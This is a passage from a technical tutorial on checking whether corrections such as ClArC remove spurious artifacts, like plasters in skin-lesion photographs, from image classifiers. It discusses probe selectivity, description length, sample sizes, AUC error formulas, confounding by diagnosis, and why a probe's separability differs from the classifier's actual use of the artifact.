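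The control task has to be adapted for plasters, because photographs don't recur the way words do. If each photograph gets its own random label, nothing the probe learns from one photograph applies to another. Every probe then has an AUC of about 0.5 on held-out photographs, however powerful it is, and selectivity is just the AUC on the real task minus 0.5. The random labels need to be attached to something that appears in both the fitting and the test photographs. If there are several photographs of each lesion, the validator can pick lesions at random, label all their photographs "plaster" and divide each lesion's photographs between the two sets.

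In an invented example, a linear probe has an AUC of 0.95 for real plasters and 0.60 for random labels, while a neural network probe has 0.97 and 0.85. Their selectivities, the differences between the two AUCs, are 0.35 and 0.12. The neural network probe's higher AUC for plasters is weaker evidence that the activations encode plasters, because this probe can recognise individual lesions and memorise their labels.

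Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They note that the ideal model for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that memorises badly. The objection has less force here, because remembering that a particular lesion had a plaster beside it is not a way of detecting plasters, whereas memorising that "the" is an article is linguistic knowledge. The better remedy for memorised lesions is to keep all photographs of a lesion in the same set. The control is mainly useful where that is impossible, for instance because the collection doesn't record which photographs share a lesion.

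The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a linear probe and a neural network probe that give different results, a case validators will meet. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe did better on the second layer of ELMo, another language model, than on its layer of plain word vectors, while a neural network probe with one hidden layer did not. They took this as a reason to prefer the more selective linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the information was present in both layers but easier to extract from the second. If a correction lowers the linear probe's AUC for plasters but not the neural network probe's, it is safer to conclude that the information about plasters is still present but harder to extract.

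### Description length

Voita and Titov's 2020 method measures how hard it is to extract a label, rather than a probe's final performance. The validator imagines sending the artifact labels in blocks, using as few bits as possible, to someone who already has the activations. The first block takes one bit per photograph. For each later block, the validator fits a probe to all the earlier photographs and uses $-\log_2 q(t \mid \mathbf{a})$ bits for each label, which is a small number if the probe gave the correct label a high probability. A small total means that a probe learns to detect the artifact from few examples.

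Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applied this to text networks before and after adversarial correction, with blocks that ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. The measure sometimes showed changes that accuracy missed. In OpenSub, a dialogue dataset, training BERT to classify sentiment lowered a probe's F1 score for the gender of the person under discussion only from 72.3 to 70.2, but raised the description length from 192.4 to 311.9 in the paper's units. Gender had become much harder to learn, though a probe trained on all the data could still find it. The reverse happened on a set of biographies, where adversarial correction lowered the F1 score from 62.3 to 57.1 but left the description length almost unchanged, at 448.9 before and 449.5 after. A validator should therefore report both the F1 score and the description length. The OpenSub change came from training without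 any correction, so fine-tuning alone can raise the description length.

For plasters, the blocks must start larger, because 0.1% of a few hundred photographs is less than one. The invented example below uses 400 photographs, half with plasters, so encoding the labels without using the activations would take 400 bits.

| Photographs | Bits per label, original network | Bits per label, corrected network |
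|---|---|---|
| First 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Next 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Next 100 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Last 200 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total for all 400 | 66 | 169 |

Probes fitted to all 400 photographs might have almost the same AUC in both networks, even though encoding the labels takes two and a half times as many bits after the correction. The number of bits depends on the order of the photographs, so the validator should average it over several random orders. It also depends on the kind of probe, so the validator cannot use it alone to decide how powerful the probe should be.

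### Matching the head or reporting a range

One way to choose the probe's power is to give the probe the same form as the layers after the probed one, because the validator cares about what the classifier could do with the artifact. The probe is then linear at the last hidden layer and nonlinear at earlier ones.

Matching the probe to the rest of the network becomes impractical at earlier layers. After the 12th convolutional layer of VGG-16, the matching probe would have one more convolutional layer and three dense ones, with over 100 million weights to fit from perhaps a few hundred plaster photographs. Such a probe could score low because it had too few examples. The validator can instead fit a linear probe at the last hidden layer, after the network's own nonlinear layers have processed the input. Matching also assumes that the head will stay the same. If other developers will add their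 own classifiers to the corrected backbone, the validator should match the probe to the most powerful classifier they are likely to use.

The alternative is to report results for several probes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) did this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects in photographs of people. They predicted people's gender from the network's raw class scores. A linear classifier was 68.8% accurate, two-layer networks 70.8% and 71.0%, and a four-layer network 70.5%. With a quarter of the data, the four-layer network's accuracy fell to 68.5%. Wang and colleagues treat each figure as a lower bound on how much the class scores reveal about gender, since a better classifier might exist.

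The narrow range is reassuring, but Wang and colleagues probed the output, which has one number per object category. A hidden layer has hundreds or thousands of units and far more room for information that only a nonlinear probe can find, so the range there could be much wider. Wang and colleagues also supply a useful baseline, an imaginary recogniser that is as accurate as theirs but makes purely random errors. It would reveal gender 60.5% of the time, so about ten points of the 70.5% exceed what the task requires. A single range for the corrected network would not separate this excess from what the task requires, so each probe in the range needs its own scores for the reference networks.

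The main result should come from a probe about as powerful as the layers that follow, with results from weaker and stronger probes to show how far the claim extends. Suppose that at the last hidden layer, correction lowers a linear probe's AUC from 0.99 to 0.62 but a neural network probe's only from 0.99 to 0.97, and that the same probes score 0.90 and 0.98 on a network trained with plasters in every diagnosis. The validator can then claim that the correction has left a linear head with less access to plasters than it would have in a network that never had a reason to use them, but not that all information about plasters is gone. If the same scores came from a convolutional layer in the middle of the network, the 0.97 would be the better guide to what the remaining layers could use, and there would be little evidence that the correction had made plasters unavailable to them.

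## How many artifact images are needed, and which ones

Artifact images are often scarce. A developer may have only a few dozen photographs with a plaster, and needs some to fit the probe and others to test it. With so few, a probe can by chance separate photographs with a plaster from those without one, and its AUC on held-out photographs can vary noticeably from one sample to the next. The choice of photographs matters too, because a probe that has seen plasters only beside moles may learn to recognise moles.

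### Separation by chance

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a hyperplane can separate a small set of points in many dimensions whatever their labels. Take $N$ points in $m$ dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than $m$ of them. Of all the ways to label the points with two labels, the share that a hyperplane can separate is

$$P(N, m) = 2^{1-N} \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

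If $N \leq m + 1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^{N-1}$, so the share is 1.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters. A probe that receives the largest value of each filter can therefore split any set of up to 513 photographs perfectly, even if the plaster labels are random. With 1,026 photographs, it can do so for half of all possible labelings, and with 1,200, for fewer than one in a million.

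A training accuracy of 100% is therefore uninformative, both before and after a correction. P-ClArC removes one direction, but the remaining 511 can still split any 100 photographs. The problem is worse for rare artifacts. Cover's formula counts all labellings equally, and in most of them the two groups are about the same size. If only 1% of the labels are positive and the activations are normally distributed, a probe can usually separate random labels for up to about 19 photographs per dimension instead of two. In 512 dimensions, that is about 9,800 photographs, 98 of them labelled "plaster" at random.

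### The error in a held-out score

Held-out photographs remove this effect, but the AUC on them still depends on which photographs they happen to be. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUC of $A$, measured on $n_a$ artifact images and $n_c$ clean ones, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_a - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_a\, n_c}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

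Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random artifact images both outrank a random clean one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that a random artifact image outranks two random clean ones. Their expressions are exact for exponentially distributed scores and approximate for others.

At an AUC of 0.90, the squared standard error is roughly $0.043/n_a + 0.008/n_c$ for $n_a$ artifact images and $n_c$ clean ones. An extra artifact image therefore helps much more than an extra clean one, unless there are already many more artifact images than clean ones. With 20 artifact images and 200 clean ones, the standard error is 0.047, and adding 1,800 clean images lowers it only to 0.046. With 20 plaster photographs, a single one can change the AUC by 0.05 if its score drops from above those of all the clean photographs to below them.

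The validator wants to detect a drop in score between two networks, so the error in both scores matters. If the two errors are similar in size and have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ times that of a single score. Testing the networks on different photographs gives $r = 0$. Testing them on the same photographs usually gives a positive correlation, because a faint plaster is hard to detect in either network. The table assumes $r = 0.8$ for the same photographs. It shows the smallest drop from 0.90 that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

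| Artifact images | Clean images | Standard error of one AUC | Detectable fall, different test photographs | Detectable fall, same test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.047 | 0.185 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.183 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.028 |

Using the same photographs for both networks therefore gives as much precision as using separate sets five times as large. The figures are a little optimistic for large falls in AUC, because the standard error grows as the AUC drops towards 0.5. The true correlation could also be lower than 0.8, particularly if the correction changes which plasters are easy to detect.

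The validator doesn't need to guess the correlation. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a paired method in 1988 that estimates the error of the difference directly. For each artifact image, the validator computes the share of clean images that score below it in the original network, and the same share in the corrected one. The average of the differences $D_i$ between these shares is the fall in AUC. For each clean image, the validator computes the share of artifact images that score above it in each network, which gives a second set of differences $E_j$. The standard error of the fall is

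$$\sqrt{\frac{s_D^2}{n_a} + \frac{s_E^2}{n_c}},$$

where $s_D$ and $s_E$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of differences. If the collection has several photographs of the same lesion, they are not independent, and the validator should instead resample whole lesions and recompute the fall each time.

These errors matter at the scores that plasters produce. In the earlier invented example, a correction lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.96. With 20 plaster photographs, 200 clean ones, and the same correlation of 0.8, this 0.03 drop has a standard error of 0.021, so it could easily be chance. With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.007.

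Published test sets can also be small. Bareeva and colleagues held out a fifth of their images to test linear support vector machines as plaster detectors. The detectors were 95.9% accurate in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and 100% accurate in VGG-16. The smallest test set that could give 95.9% has 49 images, two of them misclassified, so the difference between the architectures may be only two images.

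### How much the vector varies

Hanley and McNeil's formula treats the probe as fixed, but a different sample of photographs would also have produced a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) measured this variation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* by keeping the concept images fixed and varying the $N$ random images used as the other class. Their setup resembles the plaster problem, where artifact images are scarce and clean ones are plentiful.

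For logistic regression with a penalty, they prove that the weight vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_N$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\boldsymbol{\beta}_N - \boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\beta),$$

so its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The proof assumes that the vector converges to some limit $\boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty$. It also requires random images on every side of the concept images' mean, and activations without heavy tails.

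They fitted 50 vectors for each number of random images $N$, which ranged from 10 to 300. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to it. The table gives their curves for textures such as "striped" in ResNet-50. The last two columns are calculated from the curves for the second stage.

| Probe | Second of four stages | Third stage | Variability at $N = 30$ | Variability at $N = 300$ |
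|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | $5.58/N + 0.064$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | $2.12/N + 0.538$ | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | $4.13/N + 0.000$ | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Using ten times as many random images makes the difference of means about seven times less variable, but it barely helps the support vector machine, whose variability levels off at about 0.5. If the vectors have length one, a variability of 0.5 means that two vectors for the same concept have an average cosine of only 0.5. The remaining variability probably comes from the non-deterministic solver, as did part of the variation that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured.

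Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as the developer can afford, for anyone who needs a stable direction. They measured stability, however, and a stable vector can still separate the images badly. Their limit $\boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty$ also depends on the particular concept images. For the difference of means, if the developer draws both sets at random, the total variance is

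$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_a}{n_a} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c}{n_c},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the covariances of the activations within each set. More clean photographs reduce only the second term. With 20 plaster photographs the first term stays large, and 20 others would have led to a different limit. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images instead. The vectors generally became more stable as the number grew, in networks for images, text and tables. They also caution that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

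The error in the vector lowers the held-out AUC, and it lowers it more when the artifact is harder to detect. Suppose a layer has $m$ units that vary independently with a standard deviation of one, and the means of the two groups are a distance $d$ apart. The estimated mean difference is the true one plus an error whose squared length averages $m(1/n_a + 1/n_c)$. The distance along the estimated vector is then about

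$$d_{\text{fitted}} \approx \frac{d^2}{\sqrt{d^2 + m\,(1/n_a + 1/n_c)}}.$$

The table gives the resulting AUC for a layer with 512 units, when the best possible probe would score 0.99 or 0.95.

| Plaster photographs for fitting | Clean photographs for fitting | Best possible AUC 0.99 | Best possible AUC 0.95 | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
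| 100 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

A correction that lowers the best possible AUC by 0.04 thus appears to lower it by 0.14 if the validator fits the probe with 20 plaster photographs. A larger test set doesn't remove this exaggeration, so the validator should report the size of the fitting set alongside the score.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as they added random images, because a derivative close to zero can change sign however precise the vector is. They therefore recommend dividing the random images among several vectors and averaging their TCAV scores. These sign changes are likely to be a severe problem after RR-ClArC, which pushes the derivatives towards zero.

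### When every plaster is beside a mole

A probe can score well on a network that encodes nothing about plasters if the two sets of photographs differ in their diagnoses. Suppose the activations reveal only whether a lesion is a mole. If moles make up a share $p$ of the plaster photographs and $q$ of the clean ones, a probe that recognises moles has an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

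In ISIC 2019 all the plasters are beside moles, so $p = 1$. If half the clean photographs show moles, the AUC is 0.75. A developer could correct the network perfectly and still see this score.

A probe for plasters will often use the diagnosis too, even when plasters are easy to detect directly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. They consider activations in which some units encode only the concept and others only the task, and the concept units alone separate the examples perfectly. If the task units can separate the nearest examples by their concept labels, the classifier gives weight to the task units as well.

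A made-up layer with two units shows why. Unit 1 responds to plasters and unit 2 is 1 for moles and −1 for melanomas. There are four kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mole with a bright plaster | 2 | 1 |
| Mole with a faint plaster | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clean mole | −2 | 1 |
| Clean melanoma on pale, shiny skin | −0.5 | −1 |

Unit 1 separates the plaster photographs from the clean ones without error, and the nearest photographs are 0.5 from the boundary. These are moles with a faint plaster and melanomas without one, so the diagnosis, in unit 2, can help to tell them apart. The direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ puts them, and the clean moles, at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The max-margin probe has this direction, so it gives the diagnosis three quarters as much weight as the plaster, though this doesn't improve its accuracy. This happens even though the set contains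 clean moles, so adding some isn't enough to prevent the problem.

Kumar and colleagues also tested this on text, with networks that did not need to satisfy the proof's assumptions. In one task, a network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the network only on examples without negation words, so that it had no reason to use them. They then trained probes for negation on its activations, varying how often the negation label agreed with the contradiction label. When the labels agreed half the time (no correlation), the probe was about 50% accurate. Accuracy rose with agreement, although the network stayed the same. In another experiment, where the activations did encode the concept, the probe reached about 94.5% without correlation and more with it.

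These networks process text, and the extent of the effect in image networks is an open question. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of input, and He and colleagues found a related problem with the mean difference on chest X-rays.

A confounded probe can make a successful correction look like a failure, because the score stays high if the correction removes the plaster but preserves the diagnosis. The score also falls when a correction damages the network's ability to recognise moles, so a harmful correction can seem to have worked. Using the confounded vector for the correction itself can also damage the network. Kumar and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to classifiers that did not use the concept at all. On the contradiction task, accuracy eventually fell to chance for every level of correlation above zero. Stopping when accuracy first dropped was not safe either.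 On an artificial task where the concept was sentence length and the labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the length at that step moved the classifier's output probability by about 25%, more than before the projections.

Their remedy is to train the probe only on examples with the same task label. For plasters, this means comparing moles with plasters to clean moles, as Dreyer and colleagues did when they fitted their CAVs. An artifact that occurs in several classes needs a little more work. In ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues found skin-marker ink mainly beside ordinary moles and benign keratoses. The validator can draw the clean photographs in the same proportions as the marked ones for fitting, then compute an AUC within each diagnosis and average them:

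$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_k n_{a,k}\, n_{c,k}\, \text{AUC}_k}{\sum_k n_{a,k}\, n_{c,k}},$$

where $k$ runs over the diagnoses. This counts only pairs of photographs with the same diagnosis, so recognising the diagnosis earns nothing.

A quick check is to compute the AUC with which the finished plaster CAV separates clean moles from clean melanomas. An AUC far from 0.5 means that the vector also responds to the diagnosis. This may come from the network rather than the probe photographs. Bareeva and colleagues trained their bird classifier on mislabelled pictures so that it associated the green box with class 1. Clean birds of class 1 scored high even on a CAV made from matched pairs of pictures, because the network itself had come to represent the box and the class in similar ways.

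Matching the diagnosis doesn't remove other differences. If most plaster photographs came from one clinic, a probe could learn that clinic's camera or lighting. The comparison would be fairer if the clean photographs came from the same clinic and, where possible, showed lesions of similar size on similar skin.

### Real plasters and pasted ones

Pasting plasters onto clean photographs produces two sets that differ only in the plasters, and as many artifact images as the developer wants, including melanomas with plasters. Bareeva and colleagues did this for three artifacts in ISIC 2019. They cut out the artifacts using heatmaps of where a CAV detected them, discarding by hand the heatmaps that highlighted other things, and blended the cut-outs into 1,000 clean photographs from the classes where the artifact occurs. They then compared CAVs from these pairs with CAVs from the real artifact photographs.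 The table gives the average cosine between each plaster CAV and the change in activations when a plaster appears in a photograph.

| Network | Pattern CAV, pasted | Pattern CAV, real | Filter CAV, pasted | Filter CAV, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| VGG-16 | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | −0.077 | 0.054 | 0.080 |

Pasted plasters gave a better pattern CAV in all three networks, but the filter CAV improved only in ResNet-18. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV from real photographs was almost unrelated to the effect of a plaster.

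This comparison favours the pasted set, because the reference direction also comes from pasting. A plaster CAV that captured something real plasters have and pasted ones lack would score lower for it. The sets also differ in their clean photographs. Those in the pasted set came from the classes associated with the artifact, while Bareeva and colleagues sampled those in the real set from the photographs without artifacts, apparently without matching the diagnosis. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the confounding that Kumar and colleagues describe.

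Pairs also make the estimated mean difference more precise. If a unit has standard deviation $\sigma$ and its values in the two versions of a photograph have correlation $\rho$, the estimate from $n$ pairs has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. The estimate from two separate sets of $n$ photographs has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs are as informative as 1,000 separate photographs of each kind.

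However, if the developer makes 1,000 photographs by pasting in plasters cut from 30 originals, the set contains only 30 different plasters, and neither the formula above nor Hanley and McNeil's allows for that. A probe may also learn the faint edges that blending leaves, which real plasters don't have. Bareeva and colleagues note another problem: the green box they pasted in sometimes covered a bird's beak, so the activations reflected the missing beak as well as the added box. They used large sets of pairs to reduce this effect, which works if the object covers different things in different pictures. If the plasters always covered the edge of the lesion, the probe would still confuse the presence of a plaster with the absence of that edge.

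A validator who tests on pairs should still compute the ordinary AUC, because the classifier scores one photograph at a time, without a clean version for comparison. The share of pairs in which the plaster version scores higher is a different quantity and is usually larger. In the first two-unit layer, adding a plaster to a photograph always raises unit 1, so that share is 1, but redness limits the unit's AUC to 0.76.

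These problems mostly go away if the validator fits the probe on pasted plasters and tests it on real ones. The test then shows whether the probe works on real plasters. It can use every real photograph except those that supplied the cut-outs, because otherwise the probe would be tested on plasters it was fitted on.

### A minimal design for a rare artifact

Before settling for a small set, the developer should search for unlabelled artifact images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe a loop of fitting a CAV to the few known examples, having people inspect the highest-scoring unlabelled images, correcting the labels and refitting. CAVs generally ranked artifact images better than the best single unit did, by both AUC and average precision. This can greatly reduce the labour of finding them. For example, if 20 photographs with plasters are hidden among 10,000 clean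 ones and the CAV has an AUC of 0.99 with normally distributed scores, a person would find about 16 of the 20 by checking the 90 or so highest-scoring photographs.

The photographs found this way are suitable for fitting but not for the final test. They were selected because a CAV on the original network easily detects the plasters in them, so they would inflate that network's AUC and exaggerate any drop after correction. The test photographs should come from a search that doesn't depend on the network, such as a manual review of a random sample of the collection.

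The number of artifact images needed depends on how small a fall in AUC the check must detect. With five clean photographs per artifact image, an AUC of about 0.90 and a correlation of 0.8, the test set needs about 15 artifact images to detect a fall of 0.10, about 55 to detect a fall of 0.05, and about 155 to detect a fall of 0.03.

1. Set aside 55 plaster photographs for the test, all of different lesions, with 275 clean photographs of moles matched as closely as possible. Keep photographs of the same lesion out of the fitting set.
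2. Cut the plasters out of the other 20 photographs and paste each onto many different clean moles, varying the position and size. Keep the originals of these moles as the clean set.
3. Fit a pattern CAV and a linear probe with a strong penalty, on both the original and the corrected network, with the same photographs. Leave out a few of the 20 plasters entirely to choose the penalty.
4. Test both probes on the real photographs in the original network. If neither detects real plasters there, the pasted ones are a poor substitute, and a low score in the corrected network means nothing.
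5. Compute the fall in AUC with the paired method, and report it with its confidence interval, the number of different plasters in each set, and the smallest fall that the design could detect.

If pasting isn't practical, for example because the artifact changes the whole image in a way that is hard to imitate, the developer can cross-validate on the real photographs. With five folds, each probe is fitted to four fifths of the artifact images and ranks the rest. The validator should compute the AUC within each fold and average the five, since scores from different vectors aren't on the same scale. The spread between folds understates the uncertainty because the fitting sets overlap. Repeating the whole procedure on resampled lesions gives a better estimate.

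With fewer than about 15 artifact test images, even the paired comparison can detect only falls in separability of more than 0.10. A nonsignificant result is then poor evidence that the correction left separability unchanged, because the confidence interval will usually include large falls as well as zero.

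## Why a separable artifact need not be used by the classifier

A probe's score depends only on the activations, but the effect of a plaster on the diagnosis also depends on the head. Suppose the head is a single linear layer that receives two units, which vary independently with a standard deviation of one. Unit 1 averages 2 for moles and −2 for melanomas. Unit 2 averages 3 if the photograph shows a plaster and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the diagnosis. A plaster therefore shifts the activations by $(0, 3)$, and the best linear probe detects it with an AUC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 0.98$.

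The head predicts "mole" if a weighted sum of the two units is positive. Three possible heads compare as follows.

| Head weights | AUC of the plaster probe | Effect of a plaster on the output | Accuracy on melanomas without a plaster | Accuracy on melanomas with a plaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.98 | 3 | 92% | 24% |
| $(1, 0.1)$ | 0.98 | 0.3 | 98% | 95% |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.98 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

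Re-probing cannot distinguish these networks, because their activations are identical. Changing the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ would correct the network completely, but the probe would still score 0.98. The middle row shows that a classifier can use the artifact to varying degrees, which the score doesn't capture either.

### The general condition

With several diagnoses, the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class outputs. Let $\tilde x$ be the photograph $x$ with a plaster added. The plaster leaves the prediction unchanged exactly when

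$$(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\bigl(\mathbf{a}(\tilde x) - \mathbf{a}(x)\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every pair of classes } k, j.$$

A plaster may shift the activations a long way, and a probe may detect the shift perfectly, yet the classifier's prediction stays the same if the shift is perpendicular to every difference between class weights. This can happen even when the head uses every unit that the plaster affects. For example, if the weights are $(1, 1)$ and the plaster shifts the activations by $(2, -2)$, the two changes cancel in the output.

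ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its linear head, which has eight outputs for ISIC 2019, one per diagnosis. The differences between the eight weight vectors span at most seven dimensions, so the activations can move in at least 505 others without changing any probability. A random direction would have on average only 1.4% of its squared length in those seven dimensions. But plasters don't shift the activations in a random direction. If plasters predict moles in the training data, training tends to align their effect with the mole output. The dimension count therefore shows only that an unused artifact is possible.

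The condition must hold for each photograph, not only on average. If bright plasters raise the mole output by one and dark plasters lower it by one, the mean difference between photographs with and without plasters can be perpendicular to the head's weights even though every plaster changes the output.

When nonlinear layers follow the probed one, the condition becomes

$$\tilde f(\mathbf{a}(\tilde x)) = \tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)),$$

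apart from a constant added to all the outputs, and no single dot product can settle it. Suppose the next layer passes on only the part of unit 2 that exceeds 4. About 16% of plaster photographs exceed that value, compared with about three in 100,000 clean ones. On clean photographs the derivative along the plaster direction is almost always zero, so a validator who computed it only there would conclude that the network didn't use plasters. Yet adding a plaster would change the output in about one photograph in six.

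Nonlinear layers can also make the artifact's effect depend on the lesion. If a plaster halved the mole output, it would lower that output for moles, where it is positive, and raise it for melanomas, where it is negative. The average change over equal numbers of each could be zero, so a validator should measure the effect separately for each diagnosis.

### One backbone with two heads

Some corrections change only the layers after the probed one, so they show how much a network's behaviour can differ when the artifact is equally separable. RR-ClArC is an example, because it freezes every layer up to the one with the CAV.

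Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with the same fine-tuning without the penalty. Besides the hidden message, the brightened X-rays and the timestamps, they tested a natural artifact in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The network has to predict hair colour, and people with visible collars are seldom blond. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the uncorrected network and the number after it is for RR-ClArC. The last column gives the average size of the derivative along the CAV, in the paper's units.

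| Network and artifact | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy on artifact images (%) | TCAV score | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, hidden message | 76.2 → 74.3 | 34.9 → 57.0 | 0.84 → 0.49 | 3.68 → 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, hidden message | 81.8 → 78.5 | 56.8 → 71.2 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 8.19 → 0.11 |
| EfficientNet-B0, hidden message | 84.2 → 78.7 | 62.9 → 75.6 | 1.00 → 0.54 | 5.39 → 0.10 |
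| VGG-16, brightened X-rays | 78.8 → 78.8 | 49.8 → 77.7 | 0.86 → 0.52 | 5.58 → 0.44 |
| VGG-16, timestamps | 68.7 → 68.5 | 43.5 → 62.6 | 0.63 → 0.49 | 1.07 → 0.33 |
| VGG-16, collars | 93.7 → 93.6 | 82.8 → 92.6 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.09 |

Accuracy on artifact images rose by 10 to 28 points, although the activations at the probed layer stayed the same. The ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 rows are closest to the two-unit example, because almost nothing except the final linear layer follows the probed layer in those networks.

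The first row also shows that a network with a good TCAV score may still use the artifact. VGG-16's derivative along the CAV fell by 97% and its TCAV score reached 0.49, but the network was still 17 points less accurate on images with the hidden message than on clean ones. It may have kept using the message through directions other than the CAV, or the message itself may have damaged the photographs. For the brightened X-rays, the remaining gap was only about one point.

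Deep feature reweighting also leaves the probed layer unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues report a larger gain on CelebA than on Waterbirds. The artifact in CelebA was gender, because only 1% of the training images showed blond men. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The method also raised worst-group accuracy on two text datasets, from 65.9% to 74.7% on one where negation words were the artifact, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on one where the task was to recognise toxic comments.

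They also removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test pictures to see what the original backbones had learned. A network trained on pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time scored 73.8% on its worst group with backgrounds and 93.7% without them. When the background matched in every training picture, the network scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. A network trained only on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%. All three networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the heads of the first two gave too much weight to the background.

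Changing only the head has limits, however. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, and Kirichenko and colleagues tried to shift a ResNet-50 towards shape by retraining its last layer on images with altered textures. When texture and shape disagreed, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on the altered images gave 81.4%. Some reliance on an artifact may therefore be hard to remove without changing the backbone.

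GroupDRO can change the whole network, so its success could come from a backbone that no longer encodes the artifact. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by replacing the last layers of ordinary and GroupDRO networks with ones fitted to balanced data. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of GroupDRO networks went from 90.6% to 90.0%, so GroupDRO's advantage disappeared. After this step, no method designed to protect the worst group beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any of the paper's six datasets, which included chest X-rays with chest tubes as the artifact.

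Izmailov and colleagues conclude that methods such as GroupDRO mostly improve how the last layer weights the features. Their comparison measures how well the features support the intended task, so it doesn't directly show how separable the artifact is. It does rule out one reason to expect a lower probe score, the assumption that GroupDRO must have learned much better features to perform so well.

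### A balanced head can still respond to the artifact

Retraining the last layer doesn't guarantee that the network stops using the artifact. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied deep feature reweighting to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

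This can happen even with balanced data. In a variant of the two-unit layer, unit 1 still averages 2 for moles and −2 for melanomas, but a plaster now adds 3 to both units. A developer fits a linear head by least squares to equal numbers of moles and melanomas, then scales the weights so that the outputs for moles and melanomas always differ by 4.

| Photographs used to fit the head | Weights | Effect of a plaster on the output |
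|---|---|---|
| Plasters on half the moles and no melanomas | $(1, -0.30)$ | 2.1 |
| Plasters on half the moles and half the melanomas | $(1, -0.69)$ | 0.92 |
| None: weights chosen to cancel the plaster | $(1, -1)$ | 0 |

Balanced data reduces the plaster's effect by more than half, but the remaining effect is still almost a quarter of the distance between the two diagnoses. To cancel the plaster completely, the head would have to subtract all of unit 2, which would add that unit's random variation to the output. The fitted head therefore still responds somewhat to plasters, because this keeps the output less noisy. The best linear probe has an AUC above 0.99 in all three rows, so its AUC reveals neither the reduction nor the remaining effect.

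### Encoding without a need

Networks can also encode things that never helped them with their task, as Elazar and Goldberg's tweet classifier did with race. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with controlled training sets. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, other networks learned from an equally large random sample of the full dataset.

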